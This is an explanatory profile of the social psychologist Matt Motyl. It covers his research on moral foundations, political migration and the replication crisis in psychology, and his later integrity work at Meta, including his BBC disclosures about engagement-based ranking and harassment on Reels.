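# Matt Motyl: from social psychology to integrity research at Meta and the USC Neely Center

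## Who is Matt Motyl, and what did he study as an academic?

Matt Motyl is an American social psychologist who has spent most of his career studying hostility between political camps. Social psychology is the study of how other people and group membership shape what a person thinks, feels and does. As an academic, Motyl studied why American liberals and conservatives drift apart in where they live and what they are willing to hear. He then moved to Facebook to do integrity work, which means measuring and reducing harms such as harassment, misinformation and incitement to violence from inside a platform company.

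Motyl's career draws interest because he studied political division as an academic and then handled a platform's own research on it. He has also spoken publicly about that research. In March 2026 he appeared by name in a BBC investigation, for which he had supplied internal Meta documents.

| Years | Position |
|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | Master's student, University of Colorado, Colorado Springs |
| 2009–2014 | Doctoral student in social psychology, University of Virginia |
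| After the doctorate | Assistant professor of psychology, University of Illinois at Chicago |
| 2018–2019 | Sabbatical at New York University's Stern School of Business |
| 2019–2023 | Researcher at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021 |
| After Meta | Integrity Institute, and the Neely Center at the University of Southern California |

The entry *Matt Motyl* in Academic Tree, a database of who trained whom, lists four doctoral mentors at Virginia. The two most relevant here are Jonathan Haidt, a moral psychologist, and Brian Nosek, who is best known for testing whether repeating published psychology studies produces the same results, a question Motyl also studied.

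In his doctoral thesis, as in much of his later work, Motyl took a claim about what conservatives are like and asked how much of it their situation explains. Psychologists had often reported that conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. In *The Cognitive Costs of Being an Ideological Misfit*, Motyl (2014) pointed out that most of this research took place in communities where conservatives were outnumbered, and suggested that being outnumbered might make people rigid. He compared liberals and conservatives across communities in large national samples, then ran experiments that made people feel like misfits. Misfits scored as more rigid, but conservatism also predicted rigidity independently, so his explanation covered only part of the difference.

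### Moral foundations theory

At Virginia, Motyl joined the group around Haidt that was developing moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns that people weigh differently. Haidt and the psychologist Craig Joseph had listed these concerns in 2004. *Moral Foundations Theory*, a long review chapter by Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), lists Motyl fourth among its seven authors, so he helped test and defend the theory but did not originate it.

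The chapter compares morality to cooking. People everywhere have the same few taste receptors, yet cuisines differ enormously. Similarly, the chapter argues, evolution gave people a few moral "receptors", and each culture builds its own morality on them. It names five foundations: care for the vulnerable, fairness in dealings with others, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and sanctity, which earlier papers called purity. The chapter traces sanctity to disgust at sources of disease. The foundations are innate, but experience changes them heavily, and some cultures leave one almost unused. The theory also holds that people mostly make moral judgments by quick intuition and then reason afterwards to defend them.

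Its best-known result is that liberals and conservatives both value care and fairness, liberals somewhat more, while loyalty, authority and sanctity matter more to people the further right they are. Among 80,322 American visitors to the group's research website, Graham and colleagues report correlations with conservatism of −0.35 for care and −0.44 for fairness, against 0.47 for loyalty, 0.56 for authority and 0.58 for sanctity. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) The website's visitors were self-selected, but the pattern also appeared in a representative American sample.

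The chapter also covers a finding more directly related to political hostility. When people filled in the questionnaire as they imagined a typical liberal or conservative would, they got the direction of the differences right but overestimated their size, imagining a gap larger than the real one between even the most extreme partisans.

The most direct criticism concerns the number of foundations. The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues argue that there is only one, and that all moral judgment is based on perceiving that somebody intends harm and somebody suffers it. On this view, a person who condemns a harmless but disgusting act still perceives a victim. Graham and colleagues reply that such a theory must either ignore what it cannot explain, such as the role of disgust, or stretch the word "harm" to cover anything people think is bad. They also cite experiments in which a wrongdoer's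 intent was central to judgments of assault but mattered much less in judgments of incest, which is unexpected if both judgments come from one process.

That is a good reply to anyone who uses "harm" to mean injury in the ordinary sense. It is weaker against a theory of *perceived* harm, because a believer who condemns the desecration of a holy book may sincerely expect harm to follow. The dispute is then about whether the sense of harm comes before the condemnation or after it, and a questionnaire about moral values cannot settle that.

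### Moving to live among the like-minded

In *How ideological migration geographically segregates groups*, Motyl, Iyer and colleagues (2014) used four studies to test whether differences in moral outlook make liberals and conservatives uncomfortable enough living among each other to move away. The journalist Bill Bishop had already argued in *The Big Sort* that American communities were becoming politically uniform. Community totals cannot show that migration is the reason, because people may also adopt their neighbors' views.

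Study 1 used data from 1,010,008 US residents who had visited Project Implicit, a website offering psychological tests, between 2006 and 2010. They had rated themselves on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative and given their current zip code and the one where they had lived longest. The researchers measured fit by comparing each person's ideology with Barack Obama's share of the 2008 vote in the zip code where that person had lived longest, and they counted anyone whose two zip codes differed as a mover. About 80% of people in poorly fitting communities had moved, compared with about 50% of those in well-fitting ones. Among movers, the correlation between ideology and the local Obama vote was 0.01 in the old zip code and 0.25 in the new one.

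These data are correlational, and people reported their ideology after the move. They may have moved for a job and then adopted the politics of the new place. The authors concede that they cannot rule this out, but they ask why present ideology would then predict having left the *previous* community. If everyone gradually adopts local opinion, people who stay will match the old community and people who leave will stop matching it, which would look the same as misfits moving out.

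Study 2 examined why people might want to leave a town that doesn't share their politics. It surveyed 1,236 people, with liberals outnumbering conservatives by at least four to one. Participants estimated what share of their town held their political values, and said whether they felt they belonged there and whether they would like to live somewhere else. People who perceived a worse fit felt less belonging and had a stronger wish to move, and once the analysis took belonging into account, fit no longer predicted that wish. Motyl and his coauthors conclude that misfit makes people want to move by reducing their sense of belonging. But the survey was taken at a single moment, and people who already want to leave a town may well say they don't belong in it. The predicted link between a town's actual voting and the wish to leave also didn't appear among poorer participants.

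New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) credited Motyl with devising an experiment to test cause and effect. In Study 3, 102 liberal and conservative students at the University of Virginia read a news article about the changing politics of colleges. In one version their own university was becoming more liberal, in another it was becoming more conservative, and a control version did not mention their university. Students who read that the university was moving away from their own politics averaged 2.86 on a measure of wanting to transfer, compared with 1.72 for those who read that it was moving toward them and 1.85 for the control group. They also reported a weaker sense of belonging.

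Study 4 manipulated both how students saw their own politics and which article they read. Eighty-four moderate students answered a questionnaire full of extreme statements that nearly everyone rejects. The scoring key then led those who had rejected extreme conservative statements to believe they were more liberal than they had thought, and led the other group to believe the reverse. After reading one of the articles, misfits again wanted to transfer more, by 2.02 to 1.63, a small difference near the bottom of the scale. The paper acknowledges that the procedure may have changed only what students took the words "liberal" and "conservative" to mean.

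The experiments give decent evidence that a sense of political misfit makes people feel less at home and more inclined to move, but they do not show that anyone actually moved. The paper calls its effects modest and says that jobs, safety and clean air may matter more. Motyl was less cautious later, when he told UIC Today, in *Psychology behind place, politics*, that people are disproportionately likely to move to find neighbors who share their values.

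Later research has mostly supported the finding that people want to leave places where their politics don't fit, but it has found smaller consequences. *Abortion laws after Dobbs decision may accelerate ideological migration* (Dolan, 2025) found that after the Supreme Court returned abortion law to the states in 2022, people in states expected to adopt policies they opposed reported feeling that they belonged less and wanting more to move. This is similar to Study 2, but in a new setting.

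Mummolo and Nall (2017) argued in *Why Partisans Do Not Sort* that practical constraints limit political segregation. *Does Residential Sorting Explain Geographic Polarization* used voter files to track where registered Democrats and Republicans actually moved, and found that politics predicted their destinations, but weakly compared with nonpolitical factors. A study of migration between American counties had a similar result. One of its researchers says in Penn State's *Politically extreme counties may act as magnets, migration patterns suggest* that economic factors still explain more of the variation.

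Some people do move for politics. OPB's *The red state, blue state divide is real* (2026) describes a man who set up a project called Flee Red States and counts 40 completed property deals from it. The paper's psychological claim has held up better than the suggestion that such moves have done much to change the political map.

### Avoiding the other side's opinions

In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) examined whether liberals or conservatives are more inclined to avoid hearing opposing views. Several earlier studies had found conservatives more inclined to do so, while an analysis of Facebook behavior had found liberals more so. The three researchers suspected that many of these studies had also measured other things, such as how much material from each side was available.

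They therefore tested whether people would give up a chance at more money to avoid reading opposing views. In September 2015 they recruited 202 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked whether same-sex marriage should be legal everywhere in the country. Each person could read eight statements against their own view and enter a draw for $10, or read eight statements they agreed with and enter a draw for $7. Overall, 63% chose the $7 draw, including 64% of supporters (94 of 148) and 61% of opponents (33 of 54). When they repeated the study with 245 new participants, 61% of supporters and 63% of opponents made that choice.

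People gave up a chance at an extra $3 without knowing the odds of winning, so the sacrifice may have been worth pennies. The experiment also had no neutral reading option, so it is unclear whether people were avoiding the other side's views or simply enjoying their own. With only 54 opponents in the first sample, the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of ten points.

The remaining studies asked people directly how interested they were in hearing from each side on elections in the United States and Canada and on issues such as abortion and gun control. Romney voters seemed slightly more averse than Obama voters in one study, and left-wing Canadians more averse than Conservatives in another. American partisans rated listening to the other side about the same as taking out the trash, though they preferred it to having a tooth pulled. People said they expected anger, effort and damage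 to their relationship with the speaker. When Frimer and colleagues pooled the results, they found that liberals preferred their own side by 0.62 standard deviations and conservatives by 0.58, with no detectable difference between the groups. This result draws on more than 2,400 responses and is better evidence of similarity than the wager alone.

Research on a related question also offers support. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and Clark, 2018) combined many studies of how people judge otherwise identical information when it helps or hurts their own side, and found bias on both the left and the right. It did not repeat the money experiment, because judging an argument unfairly is different from refusing to read it. The support is also not entirely independent, since Peter Ditto had been one of Motyl's co-authors on the moral foundations chapter.

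### Civil Politics and OpenMind

Motyl also wanted to put his research to use, so with Haidt and Ravi Iyer he created CivilPolitics.org, a nonprofit that teaches the public evidence-based ways to improve conversation between opposed groups. Iyer was already a psychologist at the University of Southern California, and he and Motyl worked together long before either took a role at its Neely Center. Both helped write the 2013 moral foundations chapter, and Iyer was second author on the migration paper.

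In IVN's *Academics Help Us Understand How Best to Bridge Political Divisions* (2014), Iyer explained that Civil Politics aimed to learn from groups already doing this work as well as advise them. One such group, the Village Square, gave the researchers a setting for their studies. By 2018 Motyl was executive director of Civil Politics, and in his Coursalytics biography, *Matt Motyl*, he described overseeing field studies in 43 states.

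The same biography describes OpenMind, a free online program he was helping to develop. It teaches students about cognitive biases and encourages them to admit the limits of what they know. Students from 130 colleges and universities had completed it in spring 2018, and he wrote that it "seems to be reducing" their dislike of the other party. He was right to hedge, because students who finish such a course may differ from those who drop it, and feelings about politics change over a semester even without one. He expected data from three randomized trials, in which chance decides who takes the program, to start arriving that autumn.

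## What did he find about the reliability of his own field?

While Motyl was a doctoral student, many psychologists began to doubt the findings in their own journals. A researcher interviewed by The Psychologist dates the change to 2011, when colleagues exposed the social psychologist Diederik Stapel for fraud and a leading journal published nine experiments in which Daryl Bem claimed to show that future events can affect people in the present. The paper "False-Positive Psychology" then persuaded many researchers that some of their usual research practices contributed to the problem.

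The worry was about replicability, or whether a study's result appears again when somebody repeats it with new data. Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below .05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there is no effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study reaches significance when the effect is real, so a study with 50% power misses a real effect half the time. A field full of low-powered studies should therefore report many nonsignificant results, yet over 90% of the results in psychology journals are positive.

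Questionable research practices could explain the mismatch. These are choices short of fraud that make false findings more likely, such as stopping data collection once the result is significant, or measuring several outcomes and reporting only the one that worked. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (2012), John, Loewenstein and Prelec sent a survey to 5,964 psychologists at major American universities and offered some of them an incentive to answer truthfully. They concluded that a surprisingly high share had used such practices, and that some of the practices may be the norm.

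### The shades-of-gray study

Motyl ran into the problem in his own work with his mentor Brian Nosek. *Scientific Utopia* (Nosek, Spies and Motyl, 2012) describes an experiment in which 1,979 people from the political left, right and center saw words in different shades of gray and clicked on a gradient to match each shade. Moderates were more accurate than people at either extreme (p = .01). Motyl and Nosek had predicted this result, and it had a catchy summary: extremists see the world in black and white, literally as well as figuratively. They planned to submit it to *Science* and *Nature* first.

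They repeated the study while they prepared the manuscript. Collecting data online cost them little, and they had not fixed their analysis in advance, so they might have drifted toward one that suited their hypothesis. The second study had 1,300 participants and a 99.5% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but it found no significant effect (p = .59).

Motyl and Nosek accept that this does not prove the original finding false. The 99.5% figure also depends on the first study having measured the effect's size correctly, and the second study could have missed a much smaller effect. But they did not publish the finding. They admit that their lab mates knew about the repeat, which ended any temptation to publish the first result alone. Motyl lost what might have been a signature paper just as he was preparing for the job market.

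The rest of the article is about how scientists' desire to learn true things can conflict with their desire for jobs, because journals reward new and positive results whether or not they are true. Nosek and colleagues think few researchers would knowingly lie. They worry more that a researcher with several defensible ways to analyze the data will sincerely believe the most publishable one is the most reasonable, and a few months later will remember having planned to use it.

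They doubted most of the remedies proposed at the time. A journal for failed studies would attract few submissions, because researchers don't want to publish in a journal known for accepting what others reject. Psychologists had been urging each other to report negative results for three decades, with little effect. Peer reviewers see only the researchers' summary of their work. Requiring a replication of every finding would discourage risky or expensive projects. They wanted to keep those projects even though some of the resulting claims would be wrong, and were bothered instead by how long wrong claims survive.

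Their own proposals included reporting checklists, replication projects shared among many laboratories, a way to measure which influential findings most need repeating, and journals that judge studies by their soundness rather than by how exciting they are. Above all, they wanted researchers to open their data, materials and working records to inspection, and to register their plans before seeing results. They cite a study in which only 27% of psychologists shared any data when asked, although their profession's ethics code required it. They also cite medicine, where leading journals had made registration a condition of publication. Registration evidently made changes to outcomes visible but did not prevent them. Among adequately registered trials, 31% had discrepancies between the registered and published outcomes, and where reviewers could tell which way the change went, 82% of the changes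 favored a significant result.

The article is less convincing when it argues that publication counts matter less than young researchers fear. Its evidence is a single hiring search at Virginia, in which two of the three candidates interviewed were among the least productive on an eleven-person short list. But everyone on that list, drawn from more than 100 applicants, had at least four publications. The authors call this evidence anecdotal.

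### What psychologists said about their own practices

At the University of Illinois at Chicago, Motyl turned from a single effect that had vanished to the reliability of the whole field. He told Science News, in *Whether psychology research is improving depends on whom you ask*, that the personal attacks in the replication debate "seemed to go beyond what the data actually said." He and Linda Skitka, his coauthor on the study of avoiding opposing views, led a team of twelve to gather data for the debate. Motyl, Demos and colleagues (2017), in *The state of social and personality science*, reported two studies, one of researchers' opinions and one of their published work.

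Study 1 surveyed 1,166 social and personality psychologists, recruited through Twitter and three professional societies covering North America, Europe and Australasia. Respondents guessed that about half of recent findings would replicate, and less than half of those from ten years earlier. Half of the respondents thought the field was producing more dependable results than it had a decade before.

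Nobody defended faking data, but many respondents gave reasons for practices they had used themselves, such as collecting more data after looking at the results or reporting only the experiments that worked. According to Science News, 83% attributed selective reporting of studies to publication pressure, including requests from editors and reviewers. The figure was 39% for dropping experimental conditions and 57% for presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it. These percentages describe people's reasons, not how common each practice was. More than 70% said they would now be less likely to use questionable practices.

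These answers fit the argument Motyl had made with Nosek about incentives, but blaming the journals is also more comfortable for researchers than blaming themselves. The survey relied on volunteers, and researchers with the most to hide may have ignored it. *Gray (Literature) Matters* (Cairo, Green and colleagues, 2020) avoided self-reports by comparing doctoral dissertations from 1999 to 2017 with the articles based on them. It found selective reporting in nearly 50% of studies, and hypotheses fully supported in the dissertation were three times as likely to be published as unsupported ones.

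*Why Do Some Psychology Researchers Resist Using Proposed Reforms to Research Practices?*, a 2017 preprint based on the same survey, analyzed 1,035 respondents' explanations of when it is acceptable to skip reforms such as registering hypotheses in advance or posting data online.

### What the published articles showed

For Study 2, the team sampled 30% of the articles published in 2003–2004 and 2013–2014, before and after the crisis became public, in four journals: the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* and *Psychological Science*. The sample had more than 540 articles containing over 1,500 experiments. Coders read each one, identified its main hypothesis and recorded the statistic that tested it. Earlier projects had mostly used software to collect every statistic in an article. Fradera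 (2017), in *Is something rotten in the state of social psychology?*, notes that this also picks up numbers that test nothing of interest.

The team then applied a battery of indices that look for signs of missing or massaged results. One of them, the R-index, came from Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto. It starts from the median "observed power" of a set of studies, which is the power they would have if the effects were as large as they reported. It then subtracts the gap between the share of studies that succeeded and that median:

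R-index = median observed power − (success rate − median observed power)

Suppose 95% of a set of studies report a significant result, and their median observed power is 70%. Studies with 70% power should succeed about 70% of the time, so the 25-point gap suggests that some failures were not reported. Leaving out failures also makes the observed power too high, because the remaining studies include some that succeeded by luck. The index therefore subtracts the 25 points from 70, giving a score of 45. The score is a rough grade for comparing sets of studies, and a 45 does not mean that 45% of the findings would replicate, although a score of 50 does correspond to a replication rate of about 50%.

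Motyl's team got an R-index of .62 for 2003–2004 and .52 for 2013–2014, a decline that was not statistically significant. They wrote that on this measure the field "may consistently be rotten to the core." Schimmack himself thought that was too harsh. In a 2017 post on his blog, Replication Index, titled *How replicable are statistically significant results in social psychology?*, he graded scores in the 60s as a C and scores in the 50s as a D.

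Other indices were more encouraging. Samples had grown over the decade. Median observed power was near 80%, the usual target, though the team warned that selective publication heavily inflates this figure. Most of the indices showed few anomalies, and fewer in the later articles. But the number of results jumped sharply right at the threshold of significance, which the team called clear evidence of publication bias. Motyl said in UIC Today's *Study examines state of social, personality psychology research* that the field "seems to be improving" with "still a long way to go."

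The larger samples are an improvement because they give studies more power to detect the same effect. It is harder to claim that findings had become more replicable, because the R-index had either stayed the same or fallen. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht told Science News that an optimist and a pessimist could each pick the index they liked.

### The dispute over the coding

The most damaging criticism concerned the statistics that went into these indices. Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn had invented p-curve, one of the tests the team used, which evaluates a set of findings by whether their p-values bunch near zero or just under .05. On their blog, Data Colada, they checked choices that the team's coders had rated "very easy" and found that eight of the first nine were wrong.

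In one case the original researchers had manipulated how authentic people felt to see whether it affected their well-being. The coders should have recorded the p-value for the effect on well-being, which was .02. Instead they recorded the p-value for a check that the manipulation had worked, which was 10⁻³², although their instructions told them to exclude such checks. An error like that makes weak evidence look overwhelming. Simmons and colleagues also counted about 200 "omnibus" tests, which check only whether any of several group averages differ and so rarely test a psychologist's prediction. They concluded that the team would have to recheck all 1,800 p-values. Nine cases are a small sample, but errors among the choices that coders found easiest are a reason to doubt the harder ones.

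Motyl's team replied online. According to Fradera, they conceded some points, attributed other disagreements to differences of opinion about which statistic matters, and defended their procedure and the number of errors they expected it to produce. Motyl also said that a correction to the p-curve analysis was coming and that "the conclusion is still the same." That correction addressed an incompatibility between the team's scripts and those on the p-curve website, so it could not resolve the separate objection that coders had entered the wrong numbers.

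The critics could make this case only because the team had posted every statistic it selected. Motyl had argued for that kind of openness in 2012, and it let them find mistakes in his own paper within weeks.

### Schimmack's reanalysis

The team also gave its data to Schimmack, who applied a newer method called z-curve. It uses the pattern of significant results to estimate how many would be significant again if somebody repeated the studies exactly. In 2017 he estimated 48%, and he rejected the "rotten" label. But results with p-values between about .01 and .05 had only an estimated 31% chance of replicating. The R-index was 75 for experiments that tested the same people under every condition and 48 for experiments that compared separate groups. It was 52 for samples of 80 to 200 people, the range that includes Motyl's own experiments on students' wish to transfer.

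Schimmack was harsher by 2021, when Replication Index's *Rotten to the Core II* reanalyzed the data with an updated z-curve and added a second sample that he and a student coded from eminent social psychologists' most cited articles.

| Sample | Published results that were significant | Estimated to replicate if repeated exactly | Estimated success rate of all studies run, published or not |
|---|---|---|---|
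| Motyl's articles | 90% | 43% | 19% |
| Most cited articles of eminent social psychologists | 89% | 49% | 26% |

The last column is lower because studies that reach significance tend to be the better-powered ones. Schimmack compared both estimates with the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, in which teams repeated published experiments and only about 25% of the social psychology results replicated. He argues that exact repetition is impossible in practice, so the success rate of real attempts is lower than the middle column's figure and may be as low as the last column's. The 19% estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 6% to 36%.

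Schimmack found no significant difference between Motyl's two periods and analyzed them together, which undercuts the claim that the published work had improved by 2014, though he says elsewhere in the post that statistical power rose after 2010. He also takes the similar results from his second sample as evidence that bad coding had not inflated Motyl's results. This evidence is limited because the two samples contain different kinds of articles. If eminent researchers' work is stronger, inflated coding of ordinary work could also make the two samples give similar results.

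A related post, Replication Index's *The Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices in Social Psychology* (2021), covers more than 200 researchers and attributes the excess of significant results to questionable practices. The excess shows that nonsignificant results are missing, but not whether authors withheld them or editors rejected them. Motyl's survey respondents would have blamed editors.

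### Newer evidence

The published record has changed considerably since Motyl's team sampled it. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* examined p-values in 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024 and found that the typical study in every branch of the discipline now reports markedly stronger p-values. If results with p-values between .01 and .05 replicate as poorly as Schimmack estimated, the decline in such results is good news. But nobody can hand-pick the key test in that many articles, so the analysis presumably includes many incidental statistics, which Motyl's coders were trying to avoid.

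Direct repetition is a better test, and its results are mixed. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, a paper accepted by *Nature*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, including Nosek, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. They produced a significant result in the same direction for 49% of the papers, and the median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. The replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success.

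That 49% is close to what Motyl's survey respondents had guessed for recent work. But it covers six disciplines, and only 58 of the 164 papers were from psychology, so it is not an updated estimate for social psychology. The sample also ends in 2018, too early to show whether researchers who told Motyl they would change their habits went on to produce reliable findings.

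## What did he do at Meta, and what has he disclosed about it?

Motyl was a professor when Facebook recruited him to its Civic Integrity team, which was preparing for the 2020 US presidential election. He writes in *The Research Team Goes to Brussels* that he worked mainly on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses and orders what people see. He aimed to show people more high-quality information about civic life and health, and to reduce how much harmful content they saw. He later moved to the Social Responsibility unit. His Georgetown University biography says he worked there on COVID-19 research that reached the White House Coronavirus Task Force, but it does not name the research.

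The BBC's 2026 article on Meta, republished by MyJoyOnline, has Motyl working at the company "from 2021" in one place and from 2019 to 2023 in another. The 2019 start date must be right, because he joined before the 2020 election, left in 2023 and counts four years in the industry. The article may give 2021 because Facebook renamed itself Meta that year.

Part of the election work was finding accounts that might interfere with the vote, such as those run by Russia's Internet Research Agency. In *We Worked On Election Integrity At Meta* (2024), Motyl and Jeff Allen, another former Meta data scientist, also describe the temporary "break glass" measures that Facebook introduced around the election. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) counts 63 of them. Motyl and Allen write that users saw credible news sources instead of disinformation that had spread by attracting engagement,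 and that the company policed election lies and threats aggressively. They think this probably helped protect the election, and they fault Meta for dropping the measures before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Their article is an opinion piece urging the European Union to act, and it contains no measurements of what the measures achieved.

### Experiments on the feed

Motyl told the BBC that he ran experiments at Meta, some on hundreds of millions of users, many of whom had "no idea" they were taking part. The experiments tested different ways of ranking posts. In such tests, a company randomly divides its users into groups, changes the ranking for one group and compares what the groups do afterwards.

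The figure of hundreds of millions is plausible. *Forget open source algorithms*, published in Future, was written by the leader of the team that introduced personalized ranking to Instagram's 500 million users in 2016. The team kept a small random group on the old feed, which put the newest posts first, and spent several years comparing the two. In an experiment like that, nearly everyone gets the new version.

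Academic psychologists normally need people's consent before experimenting on them. Motyl had worked under that rule for years before joining Meta, where experiments on unwitting users were routine. In the BBC article, he doesn't describe any particular experiment or its results, so it is hard to judge how much the experiments could have affected those users.

### How outrage rises in a feed

Motyl appears in *Inside the Rage Machine*, a BBC documentary that premiered on March 16, 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *How to watch 'Inside the Rage Machine' online from anywhere* (2026). More than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders from Meta and TikTok spoke to the BBC. Motyl also handed over dozens of what he called "high-level research documents showing all sorts of harms to users on these platforms."

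Several of them concern engagement-based ranking, which orders a feed by predictions of how many clicks, comments, shares or minutes of viewing each post will attract. Facebook's researchers had noticed that people react more strongly to posts that touch on their moral beliefs, especially posts that outrage them. When people react, in the researchers' words, "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it." The system then ranks similar posts higher, so more people see them and react.

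Suppose a simple system gives a post one point for each like it is likely to get and five for each comment. (These weights are invented.) A post about a library's new opening hours might get ten likes and one comment from 100 people, for a score of 15. A post accusing the library of corrupting children might get four likes and eight comments, for a score of 44. The system would rank the second post higher, even if all eight commenters wished they had never seen it.

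Motyl's academic work gives reason to doubt that people's reactions to posts show what they want to see. In his 2017 wager study, most people chose a smaller prize so they wouldn't have to read opposing views, but someone who would pay to avoid a post may still write a furious comment under it.

The last step involves publishers. According to one internal study, the algorithm "tends to reward negativity". The study predicted that some publishers would do the right thing anyway, but that others would take the "path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing", meaning their own profits, not Meta's. It concluded that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did not seem to fit the company's mission of bringing people together. It compared the feed to fast food and warned that serving it would work only "for so long".

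### Hostile comments on Reels

Instagram launched Reels, its short-video product, in 2020 to compete with TikTok. Motyl told the BBC that it launched without sufficient safeguards. According to one document he supplied, bullying and harassment made up a 75% larger share of comments on Reels than on Instagram's main feed. The share was 19% larger for hate speech and 7% larger for violence and incitement.

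The 75% figure means that bullying comments were 75% more common on Reels than on the main feed, not that 75% of Reels comments were bullying. If 40 of every 100,000 comments on the main feed were bullying (an invented number), the figure for Reels would be 70. Most users would rarely notice a rise from 0.04% to 0.07%, but on a platform with a billion comments it would mean 300,000 more bullying comments. The BBC article gives only the relative increases, so readers can't tell how common any of this was.

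Companies do have such numbers. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, the writer Erin Kissane explains that the companies have people label samples of posts and comments to train their moderation software, and can then use those samples to estimate how much harmful material the whole platform contains.

The comparison also can't show why Reels was worse. Its viewers may have seen more videos by strangers, and people may be ruder to strangers than to friends. That would make Reels' higher rates less surprising, but it wouldn't excuse the company, which could have anticipated the problem and added protections before the launch.

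Motyl blames a "power imbalance" inside the company. Safety staff who wanted to add a protective feature to Reels needed the agreement of the teams in charge of Reels. He said those teams had reasons to block such features, because "toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic." A filter that hid hostile comments, for example, might reduce replies and the time people spent arguing, which would make Reels look less successful.

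Other former employees gave the BBC accounts that fit his. One said Meta added 700 staff to build up Reels but refused safety teams' requests for two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. An engineer the BBC calls Tim said senior management told his team to allow more "borderline" content (harmful but legal posts) because the stock price was down. Tim's account is more direct evidence about motive than anything the BBC quotes from Motyl's documents, but it is one anonymous engineer's recollection.

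### What the company knew and what it intended

The documents show that researchers inside Facebook had identified that the company was amplifying content that angered people. The BBC article says they reveal that the company knew this, but the published extracts don't show which executives read the research or what they decided after reading it. The BBC chose the extracts from documents that Motyl had selected and handed over.

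Internal research may also understate problems. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate that after Frances Haugen leaked company documents in 2021, Meta's lawyers reviewed nearly every report he published internally and edited the results. He said they also blocked some studies because having the data would be "risky" for Meta. If other teams had the same experience, their reports written after 2021 may describe milder problems than the researchers found.

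Motyl's explanation of Meta's motives goes beyond what the documents show. He told the BBC that Meta sells more ads the longer people stay on its products. He and Allen wrote that Meta ignored warnings about its algorithm to pursue engagement and profit, and partly for fear of angering the political right. The warnings they cite concern changes made in 2018, before Motyl joined. He is a better witness on the Reels approvals, which happened while he worked there, but he is still inferring why other people said no.

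Meta responded, "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong." This denies deliberate amplification, but the documents describe outrage spreading as a side effect of predicting engagement, which could happen without anyone at Meta wanting it. The denial and the documents can therefore both be accurate. Meta also pointed to its strict policies, its investments in safety over the past decade, and Teen Accounts, which have built-in protections and tools for parents. These measures are real, but they don't address Motyl's claim about how Reels launched.

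A better defense is that Facebook changed its ranking. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) reports that the company stopped favoring political posts for the comments and reshares they were likely to get, and gave comments and shares less weight for all content. Ravi Iyer, Motyl's longtime collaborator, worked at Facebook for more than four years and took part in dozens of its internal studies. Facebook made these changes after finding that removing some engagement incentives reduced bullying reports, views of misinformation, and violent or graphic content. The changes count in Meta's favor, but the finding also supports the account in Motyl's documents, because harm fell when Facebook rewarded engagement less. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) adds that ranking combines many predictions, some based on user surveys.

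### Does the feed make people more hostile?

Even if ranking by engagement spreads outrage, reading that outrage may not make people dislike their opponents more. During the 2020 election, Meta and a group of outside academics tested whether it does, and they published their first results in July 2023.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, as Motyl's documents would predict. But on both platforms they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so the usual algorithm had apparently been reducing it. Over three months, the change had no significant effect on polarization.

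In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Those users also saw less uncivil language, and again their attitudes didn't measurably change.

Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, presented the results as more evidence that the platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarization. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that Clegg had gone beyond what the papers showed. Wagner considered the research rigorous but called it "independence by permission". Meta had not let the academics invent new versions of the feed to test.

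Iyer and Schroeder also object to Clegg's reading, because the experiments changed individual users' feeds for a few months while their friends, family and politicians went on as before. Publishers had no reason to write differently for a small sample of users, so the experiments could not test the last step in the documents. Iyer and Schroeder add that surveys of stable attitudes rarely detect short-term changes. This is a fair reason not to treat the null results as proof that the feed did no harm. But if surveys can't detect the harm, the case against the feed has to rest on other evidence.

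The break-glass measures also complicate the results. Motyl and Allen say feeds looked entirely different in the days around the election, so the academics may have compared their alternatives with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm.

Later experiments avoided the need for Meta's permission by using browser extensions, which rearrange a feed on the user's own computer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues moved polarizing posts lower on X for ten days. This narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

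Stray's team then ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' normal ranking with five alternatives, which narrowed the same gap by about 1.5 points on average. They compare this to undoing roughly two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. The effect is still tiny, at 0.027 standard deviations on their overall index, and support for partisan violence did not change.

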